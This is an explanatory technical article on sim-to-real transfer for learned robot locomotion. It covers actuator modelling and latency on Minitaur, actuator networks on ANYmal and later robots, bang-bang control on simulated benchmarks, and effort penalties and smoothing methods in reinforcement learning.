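The team tested the new simulator on a trot. Two sine curves per leg set the basic rhythm, and the policy could adjust each leg's swing and extension by up to 0.25 radians. It saw only the body's roll and pitch and how fast each was changing. There were three training conditions:

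- Bullet's original motors and no latency.
- The same, with random pushes of 130 to 220 N on the body, each lasting 0.06 seconds.
- The motor model and measured latency, with the same pushes.

They trained 100 controllers for each condition, using different random seeds and training settings. They then ran the three with the highest simulated reward on the robot three times each, for nine runs per condition.

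All of the chosen controllers did well in simulation. On the robot, those from the first two conditions did poorly, while those from the third earned about as much reward as they had in simulation. Random pushes, a common way to make policies more robust, did not make up for the inaccurate motor model and the missing delay. The team also reports that the learned controllers did not work on the real robot if the simulation left out either the improved motor model or the latency. They give no figures for that comparison, so it isn't clear which of the two mattered more.

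Choosing the best three by simulated reward was a strict test of the simulator, because any of the 100 controllers that exploited it would have scored higher and been more likely to be picked. The study doesn't include recordings of motor commands, so it is unclear whether the failed controllers were exploiting the simulator or were merely fragile. The team says only that policies trained with instant feedback often began to oscillate on the robot and then failed.

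Randomization helped even after the simulator was improved. The team varied physical parameters between training episodes, including mass (80 to 120% of the measured value), battery voltage (14.0 to 16.8 V) and latency (0 to 40 ms, much wider than the measured range). This dynamics randomization lowered the average reward in simulation but made it more consistent, and it narrowed the reality gap. With randomization and only the four body readings as input, the robot trotted more than 3 metres without falling in all nine runs. Adding the eight motor angles to the input raised the reward in simulation but lowered it on the real robot. The team attributes this to the larger input space, which makes the robot more likely to encounter readings unlike any from training.

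For the gallop, the policy had no rhythm to follow and could move the legs much further. The better actuator model made the robot more agile. With the improved simulator, most training runs produced a gallop instead of the slow walk, although the reward did not specify a gait.

| Gait | Speed in simulation | Speed on the robot | Power on the robot | Ghost Robotics' hand-tuned gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
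| Trot | 0.50 m/s | 0.60 m/s | 72 W | 0.56 m/s, 93 W |
| Gallop | 1.34 m/s | 1.18 m/s | 189 W | 1.21 m/s, 290 W |

The real gallop was 12% slower than the simulated one, and the real trot was 20% faster. Both learned gaits were about as fast as the hand-tuned ones, but the gallop used 35% less mechanical power and the trot used 23% less. These power figures exclude heat lost in the motor windings.

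Tan later co-authored a review, *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020), which names actuator dynamics and missing latency as the main causes of error in the team's simulations of legged robots. The review acknowledges that the field has no consensus on which sources of error matter most. It also describes a problem with latency that better physics doesn't solve. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the next state depends only on the state the policy has observed and the action it takes, but with latency, the robot's state has already changed by the time the action arrives. Two widely used algorithms, soft actor-critic and QT-Opt, learned simulated walking and grasping tasks efficiently at zero latency and failed when the researchers increased it.

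Minitaur was unusually easy to model. The manufacturer's specification gave the torque constant and the resistance, and the team could take a robot apart to measure and weigh the pieces. The robot had no gearbox or spring between motor and leg, so the torque calculated from the motor equations was close to the torque at the joint.

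## 2019: a neural network in place of ANYmal's actuators

Unlike Minitaur, ANYmal has a gearbox and a spring between each motor and the leg, so the motor equations alone predict the joint torque poorly. Hwangbo and colleagues simulated the robot's rigid links and ground contacts with ordinary physics, but trained a small neural network on recordings from the real robot to predict the torque at each joint. Later papers call this an actuator network.

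### A spring between motor and leg

ANYmal has 12 series elastic actuators, three in each leg. Each contains an electric motor, a high-ratio gearbox, a spring and two encoders, which measure the joint's angle and the spring's twist. The spring sits between the gearbox and the joint's output, so all of the joint's torque passes through it. That torque equals the spring's stiffness times its twist, so the actuator can calculate it from the measured twist.

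A torque sensor after the gearbox could do the same job, but Ha and colleagues warn that hard impacts can saturate or damage one. Springs protect a robot in collisions and can also store energy, according to *Learning to Exploit Elastic Actuators for Quadruped Locomotion* (2022). (The researchers behind that work trained their controller directly on an elastic quadruped, so they needed no actuator model.)

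The drawback is that the motor has to wind the spring before any torque reaches the joint. Suppose the spring has an illustrative stiffness of 300 N·m per radian and the joint does not move. To go from +40 to −40 N·m, the motor must turn its end of the spring through 80/300 = 0.27 radians, which takes 22 ms at 12 rad/s, ANYmal's top joint speed. Going from +4 to −4 N·m takes 2.2 ms. A simulated delay that fits the small change is therefore ten times too short for the large one.

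The electronics add further stages. For each command:

1. A PD controller turns the target angle into a desired torque.
2. A second controller turns the desired torque into a desired current.
3. A third turns the desired current into voltages for the motor's windings.
4. The motor's torque passes through the gearbox and twists the spring, which applies torque to the joint.

Each stage has its own constants, and several have internal states that the robot does not report, such as the motor's speed on the far side of the spring. An earlier analytical model by Gehring and colleagues had nearly a hundred parameters. Engineers had to determine them by experiment or take them from data sheets, and many manufacturers don't publish enough detail in those. Hwangbo and colleagues estimate that building such a model for ANYmal takes at least three weeks, even with a similar published model to work from.

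### From joint history to torque

The network replaces all four stages. It handles one joint at a time and has six inputs:

torque(t) = f( e(t), e(t − 10 ms), e(t − 20 ms), v(t), v(t − 10 ms), v(t − 20 ms) )

Here e is the position error (the target angle minus the measured angle) and v is the joint's velocity. The joint's absolute angle is not an input, because the actuator is symmetrical and behaves the same at every angle.

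The six numbers pass through three hidden layers of 32 units each. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, using its own weights, and applies the softsign function, x/(1 + |x|), which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A final weighted sum gives the torque. The network has about 2,400 adjustable numbers, far more than the analytical model, but training sets them all at once, so nobody has to measure them. The team also tried tanh, a similar S-shaped function. It was about as accurate, but the network took 31.6 microseconds to evaluate all 12 joints, compared with 12.2 with softsign.

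The older inputs let the network reproduce delay. If a joint's torque simply arrived 10 ms late, the network could learn to use the error and velocity from 10 ms ago and ignore the current ones. A gradual lag would need a blend of old and new values. In principle, the network can also infer the hidden states from the history. Hwangbo and colleagues assume it can, because otherwise the robot's measurements would not be enough to control it well either.

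They chose the spacing of the history by trial and error. The robot recorded data 400 times a second, and the network uses every fourth sample. A denser history takes more computation and makes overfitting more likely, where the network memorises its training data and predicts new data badly. Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks*, suspect that this overfitting happens because neighbouring samples are so similar. They gave their own network the difference between each past value and the current one, and found that short spacings then worked best.

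During policy training, the simulation repeats a short loop:

1. The policy reads the robot's state and recent joint history, and outputs 12 target angles.
2. The actuator network converts each joint's errors and velocities into a torque.
3. The physics engine applies the 12 torques, works out the ground contacts and advances the robot by one step.
4. The new errors and velocities enter the history.

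The policy can still command an instant reversal of torque, but the simulated joint responds roughly as slowly as the real one, so strategies that depend on instant torque no longer earn extra reward. The networks took up about half of the computing time, but the simulator still ran nearly 500,000 steps a second on a desktop computer, about a thousand times faster than real time.

### Four minutes of recordings

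Training an actuator network requires matched records of errors, velocities and measured torques. To collect them, the team used a simple hand-written controller that moved ANYmal's feet along sine waves. The feet repeatedly made and broke contact with the ground, as they would in walking, and people pushed the robot by hand to vary the data. Recording took less than four minutes. The 12 actuators are identical and were recorded at the same time, so four minutes at 400 samples a second would give about 1.15 million samples (12 × 400 × 240). The team trained on roughly 90% of the data and kept the rest for validation.

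The sine waves had amplitudes of 5 to 10 cm and frequencies of 1 to 25 Hz. The leg probably could not follow the fastest ones. A 5 cm sine wave at 25 Hz has a peak speed of almost 8 m/s, while a 55 cm leg swinging from the hip at 12 rad/s moves its foot at 6.6 m/s. Such commands are useful in this kind of dataset because they show how the actuator behaves when it falls behind.

The recordings had to cover a wide range of frequencies. When the range was too narrow, the trained network produced unnatural oscillations, which appeared in simulation while the policy was still training. Hwangbo and colleagues don't explain why, but the network's inputs suggest a reason. In a 2 Hz movement, 20 ms is only 4% of a cycle, so the three position errors are nearly equal. In a 25 Hz vibration, 10 ms is a quarter of a cycle and 20 ms is half, so the oldest error has the opposite sign to the newest. That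 pattern is missing from the training data of a network trained only on slow movements, so the network must extrapolate to predict the torque.

The timing of the network's predicted torque matters more than its size, because torque at the wrong point in the cycle adds energy to a vibration, as in a PD loop with too much delay. Friction damps small vibrations in a real joint, but the network may not reproduce that damping for inputs unlike its training data. A tiny vibration can therefore grow in the simulator, though the real joint would not have this instability.

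Even the wide dataset leaves a gap at high frequencies. The locomotion policies ran at 200 Hz and could reverse a command at every step, producing an oscillation of up to 100 Hz, four times the frequency of the fastest foot motion the team commanded. Hwangbo and colleagues acknowledge that the sparse history may miss dynamics above 100 Hz, and say that a reward penalty on abrupt changes partly compensates.

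### Accuracy and the two models that failed

The network's torque predictions were much closer to the measurements than the ideal model's.

| Data | Ideal model, average error | Actuator network, average error |
|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 3.55 N·m | 0.740 N·m |
| Recordings of trained policies | 5.74 N·m | 0.966 N·m |

The second row is the harder test because the trained policies made movements that were not in the network's training data, while the validation samples came from the same few minutes as that data. The policies had also trained for hours in a simulator built on this network, so they could have drifted towards movements that it predicted badly. The network's error rose by 31%, but was still only a sixth of the ideal model's and about 2.4% of the joint's maximum torque. The torque measurement has a resolution of 0.2 N·m.

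ANYmal fell before completing a step with policies trained on either the ideal model or a hand-built analytical model, although the rest of the training procedure was the same. The analytical model ran the actuator's real control code, with physical parameters from experiments and design files. The team spent more than a week adjusting its latency, damping and friction by hand to match measured torque.

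This is strong evidence that the network was responsible for the successful transfer to ANYmal. All three policies trained with the same penalty on abrupt changes, the same sensor noise and the same random variations in the body's mass and dimensions, yet the other two still failed. But the ablation (a comparison that removes or replaces one part of a method) covers only one robot. The team also built the analytical model itself, and specialists with more time might have tuned it better. The team gives no torque error for that model, so readers can't tell how accurate a model has to be before a policy transfers.

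The cause of the failures is even less certain. Hwangbo and colleagues suspected delays but did not test them separately, for example by adding a fixed latency to the ideal model. Friction is another possible cause. Their PD controller used a stiffness of 50 N·m per radian and a damping gain of only 0.1 N·m·s/rad. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) fitted a simple joint model to a newer ANYmal and found a delay of 7.5 ms and mechanical damping of around 5 N·m·s/rad. If the 2019 joints were similar, they had about fifty times as much damping as the controller supplied. A policy trained on simulated joints without this damping would have had to do most of the braking itself by moving the targets, but the real joints would hardly have swung.

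Not every robot fails so quickly. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that weighs more than 300 kg and responds slowly. A policy that commanded torque, trained with no actuator model, followed a 0.4 m/s command well and began to lose its balance only at higher speeds.

### On the robot

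The policy trained with the network walked on the real ANYmal and followed joystick commands for five minutes without falling. The team compared the policy with the best existing controller for the robot, which engineers had designed by conventional methods. Both controllers followed the same random sequence of speed commands for 30 seconds.

| | Learned policy | Existing controller |
|---|---|---|
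| Average speed error | 0.143 m/s | 0.231 m/s |
| Average turning error | 0.174 rad/s | 0.278 rad/s |
| Average joint torque | 8.23 N·m | 11.7 N·m |
| Average mechanical power | 78.1 W | 97.3 W |

The two controllers differ in almost every respect, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the actuator network. The learned policy used less torque partly because it kept the robot's knees 10 to 15 degrees straighter. The gap between simulation and robot measures the model's quality more directly. In a separate test at steady speeds, the policy's average speed was off by 2.2% on the robot and about 1.1% in simulation.

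A second policy learned to run as fast as possible. It reached 1.58 m/s in simulation and 1.5 m/s on the robot, whose previous record was 1.2 m/s. It used the actuators' full 40 N·m of torque and 12 rad/s of joint speed, much as the fastest solutions in the optimal control theory of the 1950s push actuators to their limits. The policy still transferred to the robot, presumably because the simulated joints responded to these extreme commands much like the real ones.

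The third task, getting up after a fall, involves many contacts between the legs, body and ground. The team knew of no robot of similar complexity that had managed it dynamically. ANYmal succeeded on its first hardware attempt. After the team relaxed a limit on joint speed, it righted itself from all nine starting positions they tried, including one that was almost upside down. Training took eleven hours of computing and covered 79 days of simulated time, which would have been hard on a real robot.

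### Later robots

Researchers soon reused the method on ANYmal. *Circus ANYmal* (2020) included an actuator network in the simulator where the robot learned to manipulate objects with its legs. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) switched the actuator network to an LSTM, a type of network with a memory that carries information from one step to the next, so it needs only the current measurements as input. The policy then no longer received the joint history, but giving it its own memory did not improve the final result.

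ANYbotics, the company that makes ANYmal, still had an actuator network in 2025, and Bjelonic and colleagues used it as the benchmark for their own method. ANYbotics trained this network, which includes an LSTM, on a larger dataset than the one from 2019. The newer ANYmal D also has series elastic actuators, with about twice the torque of the originals. In *ANYmal Parkour* (2023), Hoeller, Rudin and colleagues taught ANYmal D to jump gaps and climb boxes, often at maximum torque, but they don't mention an actuator network.

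The case for a network is weaker on Unitree's low-cost quadrupeds, which Ha and colleagues list among the most popular robots for learned walking. Robots of this newer type use low gear ratios and no springs, so a network has less to learn. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, found that the friction in an unloaded shank motor of Unitree's Go1 was only 0.13% of the maximum torque. In the same joint of Saturn Lite, a six-legged robot made by Lenovo, the figure was 0.98%, and removing the waterproofing seals reduced the friction by 70%.

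Adoption has been slow outside four-legged robots, according to Schneider and colleagues, whose examples include a hydraulic excavator and a tendon-driven finger. A 2026 case is *KlaskTron*, in which Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues built a robot for the board game KLASK. Two players move magnetic strikers from beneath the board to knock a ball into each other's goal. In the robot, motors and belts drive the magnets.

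Their policies trained with ideal PD controllers failed immediately on the hardware, even with randomized physics, while those trained with a learned actuator model transferred without any randomization. The team concludes that for this robot an accurate actuator model matters more than broad randomization. But the published randomization ranges cover only friction, the bounciness of collisions and the mass of the ball, not latency or motor strength, so the result doesn't show whether randomizing the actuators would have worked.

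The KLASK network differs from ANYmal's in what it predicts. The policy commands a velocity, and the network predicts the velocity that the striker will actually have at the next step, using the last ten commands and velocities. At 50 steps a second, this covers 200 ms. Velocity is easy to measure, so the robot needs no torque sensor. The team also recorded commands of up to 0.7 m/s but allowed the policy only 0.4 m/s along each axis, which keeps it well inside the range of the data. (The size of the dataset is unclear. The main text gives 37,500 samples and the appendix 69,669.)

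The network's velocity error was only 0.013 m/s, but the robot won just one of ten games against a recreational player. Its striker often missed the ball by 0.5 to 1.5 cm. The team attributes this partly to the magnetic coupling, which lags by about 0.4 cm when the striker changes direction, and partly to uncertainty in the camera's position estimates.

### What the method needs

A network like the 2019 one can learn torque only if the robot measures it. ANYmal measures torque through the springs in its actuators, which also make the actuators hard to model. Many robots have no torque sensor, so several later methods learn the torque, or a correction to it, from joint motion alone. Examples include *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation* (2025), *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) and the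 work of Schneider and colleagues.

The network's output also depends on the PD controller's gains, because it learns to map position errors straight to torque. If an engineer doubles the stiffness in the real controller, the same error produces a different torque, and the old recordings no longer apply. Small changes may not matter much. Hwangbo and colleagues report that raising the position gain from 50 to 80 made no noticeable difference to final performance, though they don't say whether they retrained the network for this test.

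One network per joint makes sense only if the joints don't affect each other's actuators. Hwangbo and colleagues warned that this could fail in hydraulic robots, where several actuators share one supply of pressurised fluid, and suggested a single larger network for all the joints. The hydraulic quadruped is such a robot, with 24 cylinders on one pump. Lee's team, which included Hwangbo, fitted three kinds of network to 20 seconds of walking data, each with 12 outputs, apparently one per joint. They compared these with a formula that has just four fitted constants:

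next torque = k₁R² · (q_target − q) + (1 − k₂) · torque − k₃R² · v + impact term

R is the radius of the sprocket that drives the joint. The first term pulls the joint towards its target, as in a PD controller. The second carries over most of the current torque to the next millisecond, so the torque builds up gradually. The third represents fluid resistance. The impact term, with the constant k₄, acts only when the current torque and the position error point in opposite directions, such as when a hard landing forces the leg the wrong way.

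In five walking tests, the formula's error was 4 to 6% for torques above 50 N·m, and the best network's was 16 to 24%. The formula treats each joint separately, so the coupling between joints can't have been the main difficulty. Lack of data is a better explanation, since twenty seconds of ordinary walking is much less varied than ANYmal's four minutes of sine waves and pushes. The comparison doesn't show how the networks would have done with a dataset like ANYmal's, though collecting one on a 300 kg machine would be dangerous.

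The networks did even worse as part of a simulator. Early in training, a policy falls constantly, causing impacts that are rare in walking data. The networks often gave unreasonable torques during these falls, and the policies trained with them never reached a good reward. The policy trained with the formula walked at 1 m/s on the real robot.

Saturn Lite had a similar problem with narrow data. Hu and colleagues first trained a policy with conventional randomization, and with it the real robot could walk backwards but fell when it tried to walk forwards. They trained an actuator network on recordings of the backward walking, then used the network to train a new policy. The robot could then walk forwards on flat ground, though unsteadily, and it still could not climb stairs. Hu and colleagues suspect that the network had learned only how the actuators behave during backward walking on flat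 ground, and perhaps only on the one robot that supplied the data. When they dropped the network and randomized the joints' static friction instead, the robot climbed stairs.

An inaccurate network can also create new simulator exploits. If it predicts too much torque for some unusual pattern of errors, the policy may learn to produce that pattern during reinforcement learning. The softsign units limit the damage a little because their outputs can't exceed 1, which caps the predicted torque. Schneider and colleagues train five networks and pick one at random at each simulation step, so a policy gains less from the mistakes of any one network.

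ANYmal's policies coped with some changes that the actuator network had not been trained on. The team used the policies for more than three months without retraining them, while the robot wore down and changes to its equipment altered its weight by about 2 kg. They also kept working after the robot received a new drive with a spring three times stiffer than the original.

The result with the stiffer spring is encouraging, but a stiffer spring is easier for the policy to handle than a softer one. In the earlier example, it would cut the time for a full torque reversal from 22 ms to about 7 ms, bringing the actuator closer to an ideal one. A softer spring would slow the response and take away stability that the policy might depend on, and the team doesn't report trying one. Their randomization of the body and sensor noise may also explain some of the policy's tolerance. They describe the performance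 with the new drive as robust but give no measurements.

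## 2019 to 2021: bang-bang policies on simulated benchmarks

While the ANYmal team was improving the simulated actuators, researchers at DeepMind approached violent control through the reward. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, observe that training only for task reward often produces high-frequency bang-bang control. They accept that this can work in simulation, but warn that on a real machine it wastes energy and increases wear. (Bohez had also worked on the Minitaur study.)

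### Turning effort into a constrained problem

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty, so that the policy maximises

reward − α · effort

Someone has to choose α by hand, and the right value changes from task to task. If α is too small, the effort penalty has no effect on the policy, and if it is too large, the robot stands still to save effort. Bohez and colleagues instead minimise effort on the condition that the average reward stays above a chosen level r_min, which is usually easier to choose than α. In their benchmark tasks, r_min was 0.9 out of a maximum of 1.

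To solve this problem, the algorithm trains the policy to maximise

λ · (reward − r_min) − effort

and adjusts λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, as training proceeds. While the reward is below r_min, the algorithm raises λ, so reward counts for more. Once the reward exceeds r_min, it lowers λ, and the policy can concentrate on saving effort. If the process settles with the reward at r_min, λ is the exchange rate at that point. For example, if raising the reward from 0.90 to 0.91 takes 0.05 more effort, λ is 5, which corresponds to an α of 0.2 in the usual penalty.

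Early in training, λ can become very large, which destabilises learning. Bohez and colleagues therefore divide the expression by 1 + λ. This gives the reward a weight of λ/(1 + λ) and the effort a weight of 1/(1 + λ), or 83% and 17% when λ is 5. Training starts with λ at its upper limit, so effort has little weight until the policy can do the task.

A robot can meet a condition on its average speed by alternating between too fast and too slow. In a second version of the method, a neural network outputs a separate λ for each state. On a simulated Minitaur, a single λ made training swing between slow, economical walking and fast, wasteful walking, while the state-dependent version stayed closer to the target speed.

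### Results on three simulated bodies

Bohez and colleagues tested the method on the DeepMind Control Suite, a widely used set of simulated tasks. They compared it with training on the suite's original reward, which includes a small bonus for low effort, and on the same reward without the bonus. The table gives the average reward and effort in the second half of each episode, after the cart has swung its pole upright or the humanoid has found its balance.

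| Task | No effort term (reward / effort) | Original reward (reward / effort) | Constraint (reward / effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 1.000 / 1.459 | 0.998 / 0.074 | 0.998 / 0.013 |
| Humanoid stand | 0.993 / 37.3 | 0.999 / 27.0 | 0.998 / 4.5 |
| Humanoid walk | 0.984 / 26.8 | 0.990 / 29.4 | 0.903 / 21.6 |

On the cart-pole, the constraint removed 99% of the effort with almost no loss of reward. Without an effort term, the policy kept switching between large forces in both directions even when the pole was balanced. All three policies pushed hard for the first two seconds, when the pole was swinging up and full-force switching is the best solution. The walking humanoid saved less effort, and part of that saving came from slowing down until its reward was close to the permitted minimum.

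The original reward worked well on the cart-pole but poorly on the humanoid, possibly because it penalizes force at each humanoid joint much less. It multiplies the task reward by 1 − a²/5, where a is the command on a scale from −1 to 1, so full force reduces the cart's reward by a fifth. For the humanoid, a² is averaged over all the joints, as in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*, which adapts the same tasks for another simulator. With 21 joints, running one at full force reduces the reward by only about 1%.

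The simulated Minitaur was much more realistic than the benchmark bodies. It had a non-linear motor model, sensor noise, rough ground and a delay of 20 ms between sensor readings and the resulting commands. Its reward was forward speed and its cost was electrical power, plus a fixed penalty when the legs hit the body. The next table is for a target speed of 0.5 m/s. Policies with a fixed α earned no extra reward for exceeding the target.

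| Method | Average speed | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.003 | 0.00 m/s | 61 W |
| α = 0.001 | 0.63 m/s | 251 W |
| α = 0.0003 | 0.63 m/s | 333 W |
| α = 0.0001 | 0.76 m/s | 808 W |
| Constraint | 0.55 m/s | 143 W |

A threefold change in α separates a robot that stands still from one that walks too fast. The constraint came closer to the target speed than the best fixed weight and used 43% less power. At a target of 0.1 m/s, however, one fixed weight was just as accurate and used 104 W, against 127 W for the constraint. A single policy trained for every speed up to 0.5 m/s needed 361 W at the top speed, two and a half times as much as the specialised policy.

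The Minitaur experiments were all simulated. The only hardware experiment used a Sawyer robot arm, which learned to reach for targets while keeping a cube visible to a camera. The arm moved at no more than 7 cm/s along each axis. The experiment shows that the algorithm can run on a real robot, but it didn't measure effort or wear.

### Policies with two commands per joint

Bohez and colleagues treated bang-bang control as something to remove. Two years later, Seyde and colleagues tested how much performance a policy loses when it is limited to bang-bang control.

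Most policies for continuous control are Gaussian. The network outputs a mean and a spread for each joint, and the policy samples the joint's command from that distribution. Seyde and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with a Bernoulli distribution, so each command is either +1 or −1 and the network outputs only the probability of +1. A four-legged robot with 12 actuators then has 4,096 possible combinations of commands at each step, but the network outputs only 12 probabilities.

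They made this change in four quite different algorithms. PPO learns only from data collected by the current policy, while SAC and MPO also reuse older data. DreamerV2 learns a model of the environment from camera images and trains the policy inside that model. The eight tasks came from the Control Suite and ranged from the cart-pole to a running quadruped and a walking dog.

On most tasks, the bang-bang policies did about as well as the Gaussian ones, and sometimes better. There were a few exceptions:

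- On the cart-pole swing-up task, whose reward includes the effort bonus, they balanced the pole but kept losing reward because they could not push gently.
- With SAC they did worse on the cart-pole tasks, where they tended to settle on a strategy too early.
- With DreamerV2 they did badly at spinning an object with a simulated finger, a task that the Gaussian version also found difficult.

The team then sorted each ordinary Gaussian policy's commands over 1,000 steps into 11 bins between −1 and 1. On the finger, walker and quadruped tasks, the commands were concentrated in the outermost bins, although the policies could output any value in between. On the cart-pole, the policy used extreme commands for the swing-up and commands near zero for balancing. The humanoid's behaviour varied between joints and between training runs.

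The quadruped result is informative because the robot's actuators are not ideal. According to DeepMind's description of the suite, they are position actuators with a filter that has a 100 ms timescale. If this is a simple lag, its bandwidth is only about 1.6 Hz, and it would pass about 8% of the 20 Hz alternation produced by a policy that reversed its command 40 times a second. The Gaussian policies still chose extreme commands. This fits the theory, in which full-force commands can be optimal even when a lag smooths the force. With a slow filter, an extreme target angle is also the quickest way to get a leg moving.

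### Separating exploration from the final solution

The scores may be similar because the best behaviour on these tasks is close to bang-bang. It is also possible that graded control is better, but the bang-bang policies made up for their crude commands by exploring more effectively during training.

To separate these, Seyde and colleagues trained new student policies to imitate fully trained Gaussian teacher policies. The student acted in the simulator, and at each step it learned to make the teacher's choice more likely. For a bang-bang student, they first converted the teacher's command to one of the two extremes. A student that imitates a teacher doesn't have to discover good actions itself, so better exploration can't improve its results.

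The bang-bang students did about as well as Gaussian students on every task except the humanoid, so on the other tasks the direction of each push mattered much more than its size. This makes exploration an unlikely explanation for the similar scores. It doesn't prove that the teachers used only extreme commands, since rapid switching can also average out to an intermediate force. The histograms are more direct evidence on that point.

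### Delay, noise and dropped signals

If bang-bang policies relied on the simulator's perfect feedback, they should suffer more than Gaussian policies when the feedback gets worse. Seyde and colleagues tested this on the cart-pole, walker and quadruped by degrading the sensors after training:

- They delayed all observations by six control steps, which is 60 to 150 ms at the suite's usual 40 to 100 steps a second.
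- They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3.
- They made readings freeze, or drop to zero, for five steps at a time, with a probability of 5%.
- They cut the control frequency to between a tenth and a quarter of its normal value.

Both kinds of policy kept a similar share of their original scores. They also performed about equally well when the team trained them on bodies with different masses, shapes or friction. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that bang-bang policies are simulator exploits, particularly because the delay was several times longer than the 15 to 19 ms measured on Minitaur. Seyde and colleagues suggest that the body's dynamics act as a low-pass filter on the commands.

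*Growing Q-Networks* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2024) supports the filter explanation. In its experiments with a simulated Sawyer arm, commands set the arm's velocity instead of its acceleration. This removes one stage of smoothing, because acceleration has to build up into velocity before it changes the arm's position. Two-level commands then worked poorly, and the arm did well only after the algorithm allowed finer ones.

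However, the similar scores of the two kinds of policy reveal little about smooth control, because the Gaussian policies for the walker and quadruped were largely bang-bang themselves. A better comparison is with Gaussian policies that the team trained with penalties on large or abruptly changing commands. These policies were visibly smoother but, in these simulations, only slightly more robust to the same sensor disturbances.

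The disturbances affected only what the policy observed and left the simulated actuators unchanged, so the results don't show that a real motor could handle bang-bang control. The observation delay can approximate delayed torque, but none of the tests reduced the available torque at high speed, limited the current or added gearbox backlash.

The filtering also happens too late to protect the motor. A body's inertia smooths its movement, but the motor and gearbox must first produce the torque that moves it. If the limb from the earlier delay example switched at 50 Hz instead of 25 Hz, it would move back and forth by only 0.01 radians instead of 0.04. The winding would still heat just as much, and a gearbox with backlash would take up the slack 100 times a second instead of 50, but the benchmark score includes neither effect.

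### When a penalty stops exploration

Penalising effort, though the natural response, can prevent a policy from learning the task at all. Seyde and colleagues showed this with three versions of the cart-pole, walker and quadruped tasks. The dense version gave some reward for partial progress. The sparse version gave none until the policy was already doing fairly well. For the walker, they set every reward below 0.5 to zero. The third version was also sparse, and subtracted half the average squared command at every step.

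In the dense-reward version, Gaussian and bang-bang policies did about equally well. In the sparse-reward version without a penalty, the bang-bang policies often learned faster, because they always push hard and reach unfamiliar states sooner. With the penalty, the Gaussian policies ended with a total score of zero. They had not yet found any reward, so they could improve their score only by pushing less, which made them even less likely to find it. A policy that could choose between full force and none failed in the same way.

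The bang-bang policy still solved these tasks. Its squared command is always 1, so the penalty is 0.5 per step for every action and doesn't affect which one the policy learns to choose. The policy therefore can't learn to save effort.

Penalties had a cost in dense tasks too. On the running quadruped they reduced performance as measured by the original reward.

Several methods try to delay the penalty's effect instead of removing it. Bohez and colleagues' multiplier does this automatically by starting with almost all the weight on the task. *Growing Q-Networks* starts with two possible commands per joint and raises this to three, five and then nine during training, so the policy first explores with full force and later learns finer control. On Control Suite tasks with effort penalties, it explored better than a version that started with nine commands and ended with a higher score than a version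 that kept only two.

Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, split training into two stages. The policy first learns from the task reward alone. When its performance stops improving, the algorithm gradually adds penalties for behavior such as effort and jerk. It stores the task reward and the penalties separately, so it can recalculate the reward for old experience and keep training on it. With a quarter of the total weight on the penalties, the two-stage policies succeeded 97.6% of the time on four simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 62.1% for policies trained with the penalties from the start. The advantage was smaller for a simulated mobile robot (65.8% against 52.4%). At higher penalty weights, the two-stage policies also began to fail more often at manipulation, so two-stage training doesn't remove the conflict between the task and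 the penalties.

### Is the simulator or the reward at fault?

Ideal actuators let a simulated policy switch between extremes at full force, and a reward without an effort term doesn't penalize it for doing so. On these benchmarks, most of the evidence points to the reward as the cause. Bohez and colleagues removed nearly all the switching on the balanced cart-pole without changing the simulated motor. More realistic actuators also did not prevent extreme or wasteful control. The quadruped's policies used extreme commands despite a slow filter. With a detailed motor model and a 20 ms delay, Minitaur still used a third more power at 0.63 m/s when the reward gave power a smaller weight.

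*dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020) describes checks that the suite's physics simulation was stable and that learners could not exploit it. Presumably these checks catch errors such as a body that gains energy from nothing. They would not flag a motor that reverses instantly, because the simulated motor is meant to work that way.

But a better reward can't make up for an inaccurate simulator. All three ANYmal policies trained with the same penalty on abrupt changes, and two of them still fell on the real robot. An effort penalty makes a policy gentler, but the policy still gets no information about how late the torque will arrive or how much torque a fast-moving joint can produce, so it could use very little effort and still mistime every push.

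Whether simulating a hardware problem is enough to discourage a policy from ignoring it depends on whether the problem changes the robot's motion. Delay and torque limits do, so when a simulator includes them, a policy that handles them badly makes the robot stumble or slow down and earns less task reward. Wear and heat may not change the motion for hours, so even a perfect simulation of a ten-second run would give the policy no reason to avoid them. The designer has to add a penalty or constraint for them.

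## From 2020: training policies to act smoothly

Rapid switching heats a motor without adding useful torque. A motor that alternates between 0 and 20 A produces the same average torque as one held at 10 A, but its winding generates twice as much heat, because heating is proportional to the square of the current. Each torque reversal also drives the gear teeth across the backlash into each other, and switching near a natural frequency of a leg or frame can build up vibration. In *Learning from Simulation, Racing in Reality*, Chisari, Liniger and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to drive a miniature race car and noted that fast-changing inputs also excite effects that are hard to simulate, such as the shift of the car's weight between its wheels.

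The best-documented case is Neuroflight, a drone flight controller trained with reinforcement learning. It followed the pilot's commands well in simulation, but on the real drone its motor commands oscillated so strongly that the motors could overheat, and sometimes the drone couldn't fly at all. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) reports an average current of 22.87 A with the best Neuroflight policy, compared with 8.07 A for a conventional controller on the same drone.

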